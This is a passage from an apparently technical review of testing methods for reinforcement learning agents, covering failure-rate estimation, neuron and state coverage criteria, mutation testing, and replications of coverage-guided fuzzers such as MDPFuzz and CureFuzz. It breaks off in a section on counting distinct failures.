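The correction can't be used with most of the searches in earlier sections because the probability that they would create a particular test is usually unknown, as with a genetic algorithm. A tester who wants a rate therefore has to sample from a known distribution $q$, and choosing a good one is the main difficulty.

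The cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe, learns $q$ in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of disturbance sequences, selects the most dangerous ones (the top tenth, for example), and adjusts $q$ to make similar sequences more common, using the weights to correct for sampling from the current $q$. The danger threshold gets stricter over the rounds until the selected runs are failures.

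Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into less rare stages. If a tenth of all runs come within 100 metres of an obstacle, a tenth of those come within 50 metres, and so on until the sixth stage, a collision, then the collision rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The method copies the most dangerous runs at each stage and varies them at random, so it needs thousands of runs instead of millions.

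In theory, a single run could be enough. Let $P_{fail}(s)$ be the probability of an eventual failure from state $s$, and suppose each disturbance $x$ leads to a known next state $s'$. The ideal sampling distribution is

$$q(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{P_{fail}(s')}{P_{fail}(s)}.$$

Every run then ends in a failure. When the weights are multiplied together, the intermediate probabilities cancel and leave $P_{fail}(s_0)$, the number the tester wants. But choosing $q$ this way requires knowing the failure probability of every state in advance, so practical methods must approximate it.

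A poor choice of $q$ can give a badly wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the lander also crashes whenever its altimeter breaks, which happens in one run in 10,000, and the tester makes only the gusts more common. The altimeter has a 90% chance of working in all 1,000 runs. If it does, the estimate would be about one in a million, a hundred times too low, and the calculated standard error would still be about 8%.

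*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability from the start, because the process also finds individual failures, including the most likely. This works only if sampling reaches every important kind of failure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that neither failure-rate estimates nor stress tests guarantee performance, because they may not cover every scenario.

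The estimate also depends on the assumed probabilities. If strong gusts in the lander example have a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the crash rate from gusts is eight times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Finding it would require wind measurements from where the lander will fly.

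## Coverage criteria for policies

An estimated failure rate can look precise even if the tests never reached the situations where the agent is weakest. Coverage criteria measure how much the tests did reach. Each criterion defines a set of items and gives the share that the tests exercised:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of items that at least one test exercised}}{\text{number of items in the set}}.$$

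For ordinary software, coverage criteria usually measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes they reach at decision points such as "if" statements. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites the space-industry standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for two levels of critical software. The requirement makes sense because a test cannot reveal a fault in an instruction it never executes.

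Tests with full coverage can still miss faults. The program that brakes when the gap to the next car is under 30 metres has two branches, and tests with gaps of 20 and 80 metres cover both. If the limit should have been 40 metres, both tests would still pass.

Code coverage is of little use for a policy, because a network runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition on every input, and a single test executes nearly all of them. The weights hold what the agent has learned, so researchers measure coverage of neurons, states or actions instead.

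Testers use coverage either to judge whether a set of tests is adequate or to guide a search towards cases the tests have not yet covered. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that coverage guidance did not help MDPFuzz find more faults. Coverage could still be a useful measure of adequacy.

### Counting neurons

The oldest criterion for neural networks, neuron coverage, dates from 2017. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

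$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi(x,n) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of inputs and $\phi(x,n)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$.

An agent receives a new input at every step. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore distinguish the coverage of a single step from cumulative coverage, which counts every neuron that has been active at any step of any episode so far:

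$$CNC = \frac{|\{n \in N : n \text{ was active at some step so far}\}|}{|N|}.$$

If the first two of a network's five neurons are active at one step, and the second and third at the next, coverage is 40% at each step and 60% cumulatively. Trujillo and colleagues also calculate both measures for individual layers.

Being active once is a low bar for a neuron that can produce a wide range of outputs. Ma and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest output during training and divide that range into $k$ equal sections. The *k*-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

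$$KMNC = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{sections of } n \text{ that the tests reach})}{k\,|N|}.$$

If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training and $k = 4$, test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 reach two of its four sections. An output of 2.6 reaches none, because it is outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage counts such outputs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give it as

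$$NBC = \frac{U + L}{2\,|N|},$$

where $U$ is the number of neurons that went above their training range and $L$ the number that went below it.

### Counting states and actions

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers, only a few of which concern agents. It describes criteria that Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed in 2024, based on the ranges of states and actions that the agent explored in training.

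Suppose a state consists of $D$ numbers and the tester divides the range of each into $k$ sections, which gives $k^D$ cells. The criteria then amount to the following:

- State boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the edges of the explored range. By analogy with neurons, it is the number of ends reached divided by $2D$.
- *k*-multisection state coverage is the number of cells visited divided by $k^D$.
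- Action boundary coverage and *k*-multisection action coverage do the same for actions, such as a steering angle.
- State–action coverage is the number of combinations of a cell and an action that occurred, divided by $k^D|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.
- Pairwise coverage considers two of the state's numbers at a time. It is the number of combinations of two sections that occurred, divided by $\binom{D}{2}k^2$.

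Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids a grid over the full state space. His approximate pseudo-coverage uses t-SNE, a technique that draws a flat map of high-dimensional points and tries to keep similar points close together. He lays a grid over the map and measures how much of it the visited states occupy:

$$APC = \frac{\text{grid cells that contain a visited state}}{\text{all grid cells}}.$$

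The visited states also set the edges of the grid, so the score has no fixed scale. Suppose the tests fill 60 of 100 cells, and a new test then reaches a very different state. The grid stretches to include that state, the older states now occupy only 35 cells, and coverage falls to 36% even though the tests have explored more. Tests that stay in one small region can also score high coverage, because the grid covers only that region.

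### What 100% would mean

| Criterion | Meaning of a full score | What can put it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Every neuron was active at least once | Neurons that no valid input activates |
| *k*-multisection neuron | Every neuron's outputs covered its whole training range | Gaps in that range |
| Neuron boundary | Every neuron went above and below its training range | Limits on what a neuron can output |
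| State boundary | Every number in the state reached both ends of its range | An agent that avoids extremes |
| *k*-multisection state | The tests visited every cell | Physically impossible states |
| State–action | Every action occurred in every cell | A policy that always picks the same action in a cell |
| Pairwise | Every combination of two sections occurred | Impossible combinations |
| Pseudo-coverage | Visited states filled the map | Blank areas that match no state |

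Coverage items that no test can satisfy can badly distort a score. Many networks use neurons that never output less than zero. If such a neuron has output zero during training, no test can push it below its training range. In a network made up of these neurons, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%.

States have the same problem. Dividing position and velocity into ten sections each gives Mountain Car 100 cells. In the leftmost column, between positions −1.2 and −1.02, a car moving right has just turned round or left the wall. It gains at most about 0.0035 in velocity per step, so it can't exceed roughly 0.035 before it leaves the column. The column's two cells for rightward velocities above 0.042 therefore can't be reached in normal play.

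Full state–action coverage is harder to reach than full state coverage. Mountain Car, divided into 100 cells with three actions each, has 300 cell–action pairs, but a deterministic policy that picks one action per cell can produce only 100 of them, so even tests that reach every cell would score 33%. Scripted actions could cover the remaining pairs, as in the action-coverage suite that Tappler and colleagues use near boundary states, but those actions don't come from the policy.

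One remedy is to count only states that the agent visited in training. *DeepCruiser* (2018) does this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next. If $S_M$ is the set of grouped states from training and $S_T$ the set from the tests, its basic state coverage is

$$\frac{|S_T \cap S_M|}{|S_M|}.$$

Every item in this set can occur, at least for the agent as it behaved during training. But a full score means only that the tests revisited states from training, and an agent may be weakest in states it has not trained on. *DeepCruiser* therefore separately measures coverage of new states within a few steps of the training states.

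Visiting a cell also doesn't test it thoroughly. The two-line Mountain Car policy from the section on opaqueness reaches the flag in time when it starts at rest at position −0.6, but not at −0.5. If position and velocity are each divided into ten sections, both starts are in the same cell. A tester who runs only the first start marks the cell as covered and misses the failure. Smaller cells would separate these two starts, but there would be many more of them to cover.

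### The size problem

If the range of each number is divided into ten sections, a starting configuration with two numbers has only 100 cells to test. Humanoid's has 47 numbers, which give $10^{47}$ cells. At a billion tests a second, running one test per cell would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Any set of tests that a developer can run therefore has practically zero coverage, so the score can't distinguish a good set from a bad one.

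Pairwise coverage is far more manageable. There are $47 \times 46 / 2 = 1{,}081$ pairs of numbers with 100 combinations each, or 108,100 combinations in total. Each configuration covers one combination per pair, or 1,081 combinations, so full coverage needs at least 100 tests.

Random testing comes close to full coverage without any planning. If the tester draws every number independently and evenly from its range, each combination has a 1% chance of occurring in a test. After 500 tests, the expected coverage is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%.

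So a high pairwise score is easy to achieve, and tests that achieve one may still miss important failures. Suppose the robot falls only when three particular joints are all in particular sections. Each random test has a one in a thousand chance of producing that combination, so 500 tests have a 61% chance of missing it, even though they cover nearly every pair. Covering all triples would catch it, but there are about 16 million triples.

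### Neuron coverage in two Mountain Car agents

Neuron coverage avoids the size problem, since even a large network has a manageable number of neurons. In 2020, Trujillo and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether neuron coverage is informative for agents. They studied two publicly available deep Q-networks for Mountain Car. Model A had four hidden layers and received the states before and after an action, while Model B had two hidden layers and received only the current state.

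They trained each model in five rounds of 1,000 episodes. After every training episode in which the car reached the flag, they ran 20 test episodes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Successful test episodes | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

In a study by Trujillo and colleagues, the model with higher neuron coverage in training did worse in testing. They conclude that good neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task. They attribute the negative correlation to exploration, which activates many neurons but includes many useless actions.

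Exploration probably explains only a small part of the link between low reward and high coverage. The share of random actions started at 100% and fell by five percentage points per episode, so it reached its minimum after about 20 of the 1,000 episodes. Episode length may matter more. A car that fails drives for all 200 steps and loses a point at each one, which lowers its reward. If coverage counts every neuron that was active at any point in the episode, the extra steps can also raise coverage.

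Trujillo and colleagues also noticed that the coverage of the last layer, which outputs the Q-values, rose and fell with the reward. The car earned 10 points at the flag and lost one point at every other step, so with their discount factor of 0.99, an accurate Q-value is positive only within about ten steps of the flag. If a neuron counted as active when its output was above zero, the last layer's coverage may simply have reflected whether the car was about to reach the flag.

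When coverage correlates negatively with reward, tests that add coverage tend to earn low rewards, so they may be good at exposing failures. According to Guo and colleagues, Shi, Yin and Zheng also found a negative correlation for their state and action criteria, and they used the rewards of coverage-increasing sequences to judge how well these sequences detect errors. But the correlation doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage finds more failures than another of the same size, which an adequacy measure should predict.

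### Coverage and fault detection

Most research on that question concerns image classifiers. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary test images with images that four attack methods had altered to cause mistakes. They found higher coverage with the altered images and concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

Part of that effect may be automatic, because adding inputs to a test set can only raise its coverage or leave it unchanged, whether or not they reveal mistakes. A fair comparison therefore uses sets of equal size. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ming Yan and co-workers that did this, varying only the share of attack images. Criteria based on neuron outputs did not correlate positively with the number of errors, but surprise coverage did, which measures how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with training.

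Adversarial images may also be poor substitutes for the natural images that a network misclassifies. In 2019, Zenan Li and co-workers found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mostly to the attack techniques used to generate them.

Yang and colleagues examined whether inputs that raise coverage are more useful for repairing networks. Using four image datasets, they retrained nine networks separately on generated inputs that increased coverage and on those that did not. The retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. Gradient-based attacks also found more errors than the coverage-driven method.

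These results don't transfer directly to policies, because an agent's failure can build up over hundreds of steps, while an image classifier makes a mistake on a single input. Neuron coverage ignores the order in which neurons become active, so this difference gives no reason to expect it to work better for agents. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* treats the adequacy of policy tests as an open question and warns that raising neuron coverage might even be harmful.

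### What low coverage can reveal

Even if a coverage measure doesn't predict failures, it can still be useful for showing which situations haven't been tested. If every test of a car has been in dry daylight, a thousand passes are very weak evidence about how it would drive on a wet road at night.

Dividing the state space into cells works well when the state variables have a clear meaning. A tester who finds an empty cell for high speeds and short gaps can write a test for it, or show that the situation is impossible. An inactive neuron is much less helpful, because the tester doesn't know which situation would activate it, or whether any would.

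The reply also depends on the list of empty cells being short. In a space of $10^{47}$ cells, nearly all are empty, so listing them would not help anyone decide what to test next. A tester can instead choose a few quantities that are likely to matter. Dividing speed, following distance and road surface into five sections each gives 125 cells, few enough to inspect. The score's usefulness then depends on choosing the right quantities, and even a full score doesn't show that the agent is safe within each cell.

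### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a more direct way to judge a set of tests. The tester plants faults in the program and checks whether the tests detect them. In the braking program, one mutant (a faulty copy) might use a limit of 40 metres instead of the correct 30. Tests at 20 and 80 metres cover both branches but don't detect this mutant. A test at 35 metres detects, or "kills", the mutant because the mutant brakes and the original doesn't.

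Developers often make mistakes in an agent's training set-up. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange and identified 48 types of fault. From these they derived 15 ways to deliberately introduce such faults and implemented eight, including shortening training, changing the discount factor and updating the network at the wrong rate.

Training is random, so two agents may differ even without a planted fault. Thomas and colleagues therefore compare groups of agents:

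1. Train ten original agents, each with a different random seed.
2. Train ten mutants with the same seeds and one planted fault.
3. Run each original and its mutant on the tests and count their failures.
4. Count the pair as killed if the mutant fails significantly more often, using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level.

In a set of 50 tests, 2 failures by the original and 8 by the mutant are not enough ($p \approx 0.09$), while 2 and 10 are ($p \approx 0.03$). The killing rate leaves out the $w$ pairs in which the original did worse than the mutant:

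$$K_R = \frac{\text{killed pairs}}{10 - w}.$$

The mutation score of a set of tests is its average killing rate over the planted faults. Thomas and colleagues exclude faults that make no detectable difference even on the training configurations. They also exclude faults whose mutants fail on more than 90% of the configurations that the originals pass, since almost any test would reveal them.

#### Weak and strong tests

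To see whether the score distinguishes strong test sets from weak ones, they built one of each. For the weak set, they ran the original agent on 200 random configurations and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failure. For the strong set, they trained a failure predictor for each mutant, similar to INDAGO's, and used it to select 100 dangerous configurations.

| Task and algorithm | Score of weak tests | Score of strong tests |
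|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cart-Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The strong tests scored higher in every case, by a wide margin in Lunar Lander and Parking. In Parking, they killed 80% of the SAC agents whose training was too short, while the weak tests killed none. In Humanoid, however, even the strong tests missed most of the faulty agents.

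*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) introduced RLMutation, an earlier tool with 11 kinds of planted fault. When Thomas and colleagues ran the strong and weak test sets on its mutants in Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, both sets killed more than 80% of them, and in one case the weak set killed more. A mutant that nearly any test kills can't help a tester choose between test sets.

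The comparison between weak and strong tests is an easy one for the method, though. The strong set had twice as many tests, which alone makes a significant result more likely. Failure rates of 4% and 16% differ significantly in 100 tests but not in 50. Thomas and colleagues also chose the strong tests with a predictor trained on the mutant's own failures, and the weak ones for being easy. The results show that the score can separate two extremes, but a developer usually has to choose between two reasonable sets of tests.

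#### Mutation scores compared with coverage

Guo and colleagues describe a 2020 study of neural networks in which Jahangirova and co-workers directly compared mutation scores with neuron coverage and a measure of surprise. Mutation scores responded more strongly than the other two to the share of error-revealing inputs in a test set. Similar comparisons for policies would be valuable, and tools for making them exist, including the framework that Li, Zheng and colleagues present in *DRLMutation*.

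Mutation testing takes much more computation than measuring state coverage. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 mutants, whereas a tester can calculate state coverage from the traces of a single agent. Mutation testing also requires access to the training program, which a company that buys a finished agent usually won't have.

A test set with a good mutation score can also miss rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most in a well-trained agent. Test sets can usually detect a planted fault only if it makes an agent fail noticeably more often. If the original agent fails in one random configuration in a thousand, a random set of 50 tests has a 95% chance of containing none of the failing configurations, even if it kills every mutant.

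## Whether coverage guidance finds more failures

Fuzzers for ordinary software use coverage as a guide. If an altered input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. In MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues applied the idea to agents, with new sequences of states taking the place of new code. Their argument amounts to this:

1. An unfamiliar sequence of states is likelier to reveal a new fault than a familiar one.
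2. A statistical model of the sequences seen so far can pick out the unfamiliar ones.
3. A fuzzer that keeps unfamiliar tests and varies them will therefore find more failures for the same budget.

Coverage guidance, which steers a fuzzer toward unfamiliar states, may not lead it to more failures. A car that weaves across an empty road, for example, reaches unfamiliar states without coming near a collision. Favoring unfamiliar tests may reveal more kinds of fault but fewer failures, because a fuzzer that stays close to one weakness can find hundreds of similar failures there. Measuring unfamiliarity also takes time that the fuzzer could spend running more tests.

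### How MDPFuzz works

MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting configurations and varies the ones where a small change makes a large difference to the agent's return. If the agent earns $r$ from a start $s_0$ and $r_\Delta$ after a small random change $\Delta$ to that start, the sensitivity of the start is

$$\text{sensitivity}(s_0) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the size of the change. Suppose a Mountain Car agent takes 150 steps from position −0.50 and 170 from −0.49. The sensitivity at −0.50 is $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$. If the agent takes 120 steps from −0.60 and 121 from −0.59, the sensitivity at −0.60 is only 100.

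The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill the pool with random starts, and record the return, sensitivity and sequence density (explained below) of each.
2. Select a start from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. In the example, the fuzzer selects −0.50 twenty times as often as −0.60.
3. Alter the start slightly at random and check that it is still valid. In CARLA, this moves and turns the vehicles on the map.
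4. Run the agent. If it fails, save the start as a failure.
5. If it passes, add the new start to the pool if the return is lower than that of the start it came from, or if the density is below a threshold.
6. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

In MDPFuzz, density only affects which passing tests enter the pool. The fuzzer then selects from the pool by sensitivity alone, so it may rarely use an unfamiliar test with low sensitivity. This limits how much even a perfect measure of novelty could help.

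### The sequence density

Measuring novelty by comparing each new sequence with all the stored ones is slow. Pang and colleagues needed 54 seconds to compare one CARLA sequence with 1,000 others, and 157 seconds with 3,000. They therefore fit a probability density to the earlier sequences and calculate its value for the new one, which takes 0.25 seconds however many sequences there are. A low density means the sequence is unfamiliar.

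Because the next state in a Markov decision process doesn't depend on how the agent reached the current one, the density of a sequence of $M$ states splits into a product:

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0) \prod_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{p(s_{i-1}, s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz estimates the numerator with a Gaussian mixture model of pairs of consecutive states, and the denominator with another model of single states. A Gaussian mixture model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, and the published settings use ten curves per model. When a sequence's density falls below the threshold of 0.01, MDPFuzz adjusts the curves to include the sequence. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps it. The update raises the sequence's density to 0.048, and MDPFuzz no longer treats similar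 sequences as new.

#### Why long episodes cause trouble

A density is not a probability and can be greater than 1. For example, a number spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has a density of 10 there. The factors in the product can therefore lie on either side of 1, and a BipedalWalker episode has about 300 of them:

$$0.9^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{-14}, \qquad 1.1^{300} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}.$$

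A modest change in the typical factor moves the result by 26 orders of magnitude, so thresholds of 0.01 and 1 will nearly always give the same outcome. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most of the densities they calculated were close to zero or infinity, and that setting the threshold to 0.01, 0.1 or 1 made little difference.

The threshold's insensitivity is a problem because a sequence density near zero or infinity doesn't reliably show whether the sequence is unfamiliar or familiar. For long episodes, the dividing line is a typical factor of about 1, which has no special meaning because the factors depend on the units. If a state is a single position, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100. Over 300 states, this divides the sequence density by $10^{600}$, so practically every sequence would count as unfamiliar.

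A geometric mean of the factors would avoid the extreme values. It would be 0.9 in one case above and 1.1 in the other, however long the episode is. The tester would still have to choose a threshold for each task.

### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five agents for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. One of the CARLA agents had learned by imitating an expert driver. In Coop Navi, three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. The table gives averages over three runs.

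| Task | Altered tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| CARLA, imitation | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 |

They then switched off the density and kept only the rule about lower returns. This plain version found far fewer failures, which they took as strong evidence that the density was useful. In ACAS Xu, the two versions had found similar numbers of failures after the first four hours. The plain version then ran out of tests to vary and soon stopped, while the guided one found another 37 failures.

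That explanation is puzzling because the published procedure only adds tests to the pool, so the pool can't run out. The program that produced these results probably differed from the published description.

### Re-running the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb examined the code and found several such differences, as well as bugs. The worst bug was in Coop Navi, where the pool was supposed to store the starting state of each test but stored a reference to the running simulation, so by the end of the run it contained the final state. The fuzzer then altered situations in which the agents had already collided or finished, which produced very short episodes. Another bug affected sensitivity because the program calculated the altered start but never ran it.

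In BipedalWalker, about one alteration in five left the test unchanged. The program included the plain version only for BipedalWalker, where it still calculated the densities but didn't use them. Pang and colleagues suggested creating the missing versions in the same way. If they had done this in their own experiments, the plain version would have lost its speed advantage, but that wouldn't explain why it found fewer failures.

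Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, wrote proper plain versions and repeated the experiments three times. The plain version then found more failures than the guided version in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi. In Coop Navi, the guided version found more only while the bugs were present, so the bugs probably affected the published result too. Fixing the alterations in BipedalWalker made no difference.

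CARLA was the exception. The guided version found more failures there, as in the original study, even though it took 24 hours to run as many tests as the plain version ran in 16.

### The re-implementation

Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both versions from the published description. They added Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. They also added random testing, which the original comparison lacked. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, including those that filled the pool. They repeated the experiments five times, except in CARLA, where they repeated them three times.

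| Task | Original code, bugs fixed | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Plain version better | Plain version found 175% more |
| CARLA | Guided version better | Plain version found 33% more |
| BipedalWalker | Plain version better | Little difference |
| Coop Navi | Plain version better | Little difference |
| Cart-Pole | – | Little difference |
| Taxi | – | Little difference |
| Lunar Lander | – | Tie, also with random testing |

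According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, the plain version found at least as many failures as the guided one in every task. The comparison gave the guided version an advantage, because both versions ran 5,000 tests regardless of how long each test took. Calculating the density more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA, so the guided version would have done even worse if both had been given equal time.

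They also checked whether poor settings were the cause by trying 20 combinations of the number of curves and how fast the model adapts to new sequences. No combination was clearly best.

The size of the gap in ACAS Xu is uncertain because the plain version's results varied a lot from run to run. The evidence from CARLA is weaker still. If the two versions were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other about one time in ten. Fixing a seed also doesn't remove all of CARLA's randomness. Both CARLA results could therefore be due to chance.

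The conflict may also have arisen because the original code caps every factor in the density at 1 and the re-implementation did not. With the cap, the product can never rise as an episode continues, and 44 factors of 0.9 are enough to take it from 1 to below the threshold of 0.01. If such factors are common, the original fuzzer kept almost every passing test, and the larger, more varied pool may have helped in CARLA. In that case, the CARLA result supports keeping more tests but provides little evidence about whether the density can recognise new ones.

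### The tie on Lunar Lander

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, but on Lunar Lander all three methods found about the same number. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures there were spread evenly over the possible starts, which would leave a search with nothing to guide it. They ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. A fuzzer should have been able to exploit this, and they do not explain the tie.

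Failures were rare, which may be part of the answer. At a failure rate of 0.5%, random testing finds about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, give or take five, so a small advantage would be hard to see. The fuzzers also used at least 1,000 of their tests to fill the pool. MDPFuzz doesn't add failing tests to the pool, so it can't search near a new failure by varying that test directly.

The result seems to hold for more than one agent. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that MDPFuzz also did no better than random testing on a different Lunar Lander agent.

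In the same experiments, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a first failure in Cart-Pole, even though novelty guidance should be most useful there because the return can't guide a fuzzer. MDPFuzz took about 0.2 seconds per test, over six times as long as random testing, which suggests that this version did calculate the density. Small changes to passing starts may have produced more passing starts, even when the resulting sequences were unfamiliar.

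### A different measure of novelty

The best evidence for guidance comes from CureFuzz, a fuzzer that replaces the density with a cheaper measure. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use two small neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $g$ learns to reproduce the target's output for the states that the fuzzer has encountered. It does this well for familiar kinds of state and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its average error measures the novelty of an episode with $T$ states:

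$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert f(s_t) - g(s_t) \rVert^2.$$

Because this is an average, it doesn't shrink towards zero or grow very large in long episodes. It is also fast. For one CARLA agent, the fuzzer's own calculations took 0.008 seconds per test, compared with 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz. CureFuzz uses novelty both to decide which tests to keep and to choose which to vary, so novelty has more influence than in MDPFuzz.

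He and colleagues ran CureFuzz with and without this measure. The table gives the average number of failures in 12 hours.

| Task | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 |
| CARLA, imitation | 181 | 53 | 86 |
| ACAS Xu | 268 | 46 | 183 |
| Coop Navi | 85 | 29 | 52 |
| BipedalWalker | 658 | 367 | 126 |

Removing the novelty measure reduced the number of failures found by 44% to 84%. The rest of the fuzzer stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the measure's effect and contradicts any general claim that novelty can't help.

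However, the reduced version of CureFuzz was a weak baseline. Like MDPFuzz, it favoured tests with low returns and tests where a small change made a large difference, but it found fewer failures than MDPFuzz in four of the five tasks. If MDPFuzz's density guidance contributes nothing, a fuzzer with only the other two kinds of guidance should have done better. CureFuzz chooses tests by adding up three scores, and the remaining two may have been poorly balanced once novelty was removed. He et al. also ran MDPFuzz from its original code, so its failure counts may be too low, and they did not include random testing.

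In BipedalWalker, He and colleagues found about five times as many failures with CureFuzz as with MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues later found about twelve times as many with MDPFuzz as with CureFuzz, and MDPFuzz ranked first in all their environments. They used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication, and it probably didn't calculate the density. It ran about 359,000 tests in 12 hours. At the 0.97 seconds per test that He and colleagues measured for the original, it would have run only about 45,000.

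Their result is also weak evidence against novelty guidance. CureFuzz started from 1,000 tests in BipedalWalker and found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, which suggests that it discards a starting test once that test has led to a failure. Kang and colleagues report that it stopped well before the 12 hours were over. Discarding tests this way can hide any benefit of novelty guidance.

### Gains over random testing

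Wan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, also report that coverage guidance helped. Their fuzzer, DRLFuzz, generated 60% more failing tests than random search. The failures were more varied too, with an average distance between pairs 4.6% to 14.1% greater.

These gains are over random search, not over DRLFuzz without its coverage guidance. MDPFuzz's plain version also beat random testing in six of seven tasks. Altering earlier tests and keeping those with lower returns can be enough to produce such a gain, so we can't tell from the 60% how much coverage contributed. The improvement in variety is harder to explain this way, because altering earlier tests tends to produce similar ones.

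*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents Prior Random Testing, which Weibin Lin and Zheng Zheng helped to develop after working on DRLFuzz. The method still aims to spread tests out, but it does so across starting configurations rather than state sequences. It therefore doesn't need to model how the agent behaves, though two very different starts can lead to nearly the same episode.

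### What remains open

A tester has little reason to use MDPFuzz's density. It takes a lot of computation, its threshold has no clear meaning in long episodes, and MDPFuzz without it did at least as well with the same number of tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend simpler fuzzers instead, but they caution that their conclusion may not extend to other kinds of coverage guidance.

Guidance is most likely to be worthwhile in slow simulators such as CARLA, where even a long calculation adds little to the time a test takes. A convincing experiment would compare CureFuzz or DRLFuzz with a version that has no novelty measure and has had its other settings retuned. It would need to run each version more than three times, on agents that seldom fail.

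Seeking novelty might also reveal more kinds of failure, even when it doesn't reveal more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb's two-dimensional maps of the failures each method found offer little support for this idea. In CARLA and Coop Navi, both fuzzers' failures formed clusters, while those from random testing were more spread out. But each CARLA test in their study consisted of 406 numbers, and a two-dimensional map can easily misrepresent how different such tests are.

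## Counting distinct failures and comparing search methods

Whether one method finds more varied failures than another depends on what counts as the same failure. Ideally, two failures would count as the same if a single repair fixed both. Nobody can check that before repairing the agent, and retraining changes its behaviour everywhere, so researchers compare starting configurations and traces instead.

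### Three ways to count

Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if they differ in either the starting state or the trajectory. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. That can happen, but the definition also counts two failures as distinct when the car starts a millimetre away and makes the same mistake. With continuous inputs, nearly every failing test therefore counts as distinct.

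The alternatives put similar failures into groups, based either on the configurations (the inputs) or on the traces (the behaviour). Suppose methods A and B test a driving agent and find five failures between them:

| Failure | Found by | Sharpest bend | Where the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60° | 20 m |
| 2 | A | 61° | 23 m |
| 3 | A | 120° | 28 m |
| 4 | B | 119° | 27 m |
| 5 | B | 121° | 80 m |

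A common way to form groups is k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters so that each point is close to the average of its cluster. Applied to all five failures together, it gives these counts:

| Definition | Kinds found by A | Kinds found by B |
|---|---|---|
| Different start | 3 | 2 |
| Bend, two clusters | 2 | 1 |
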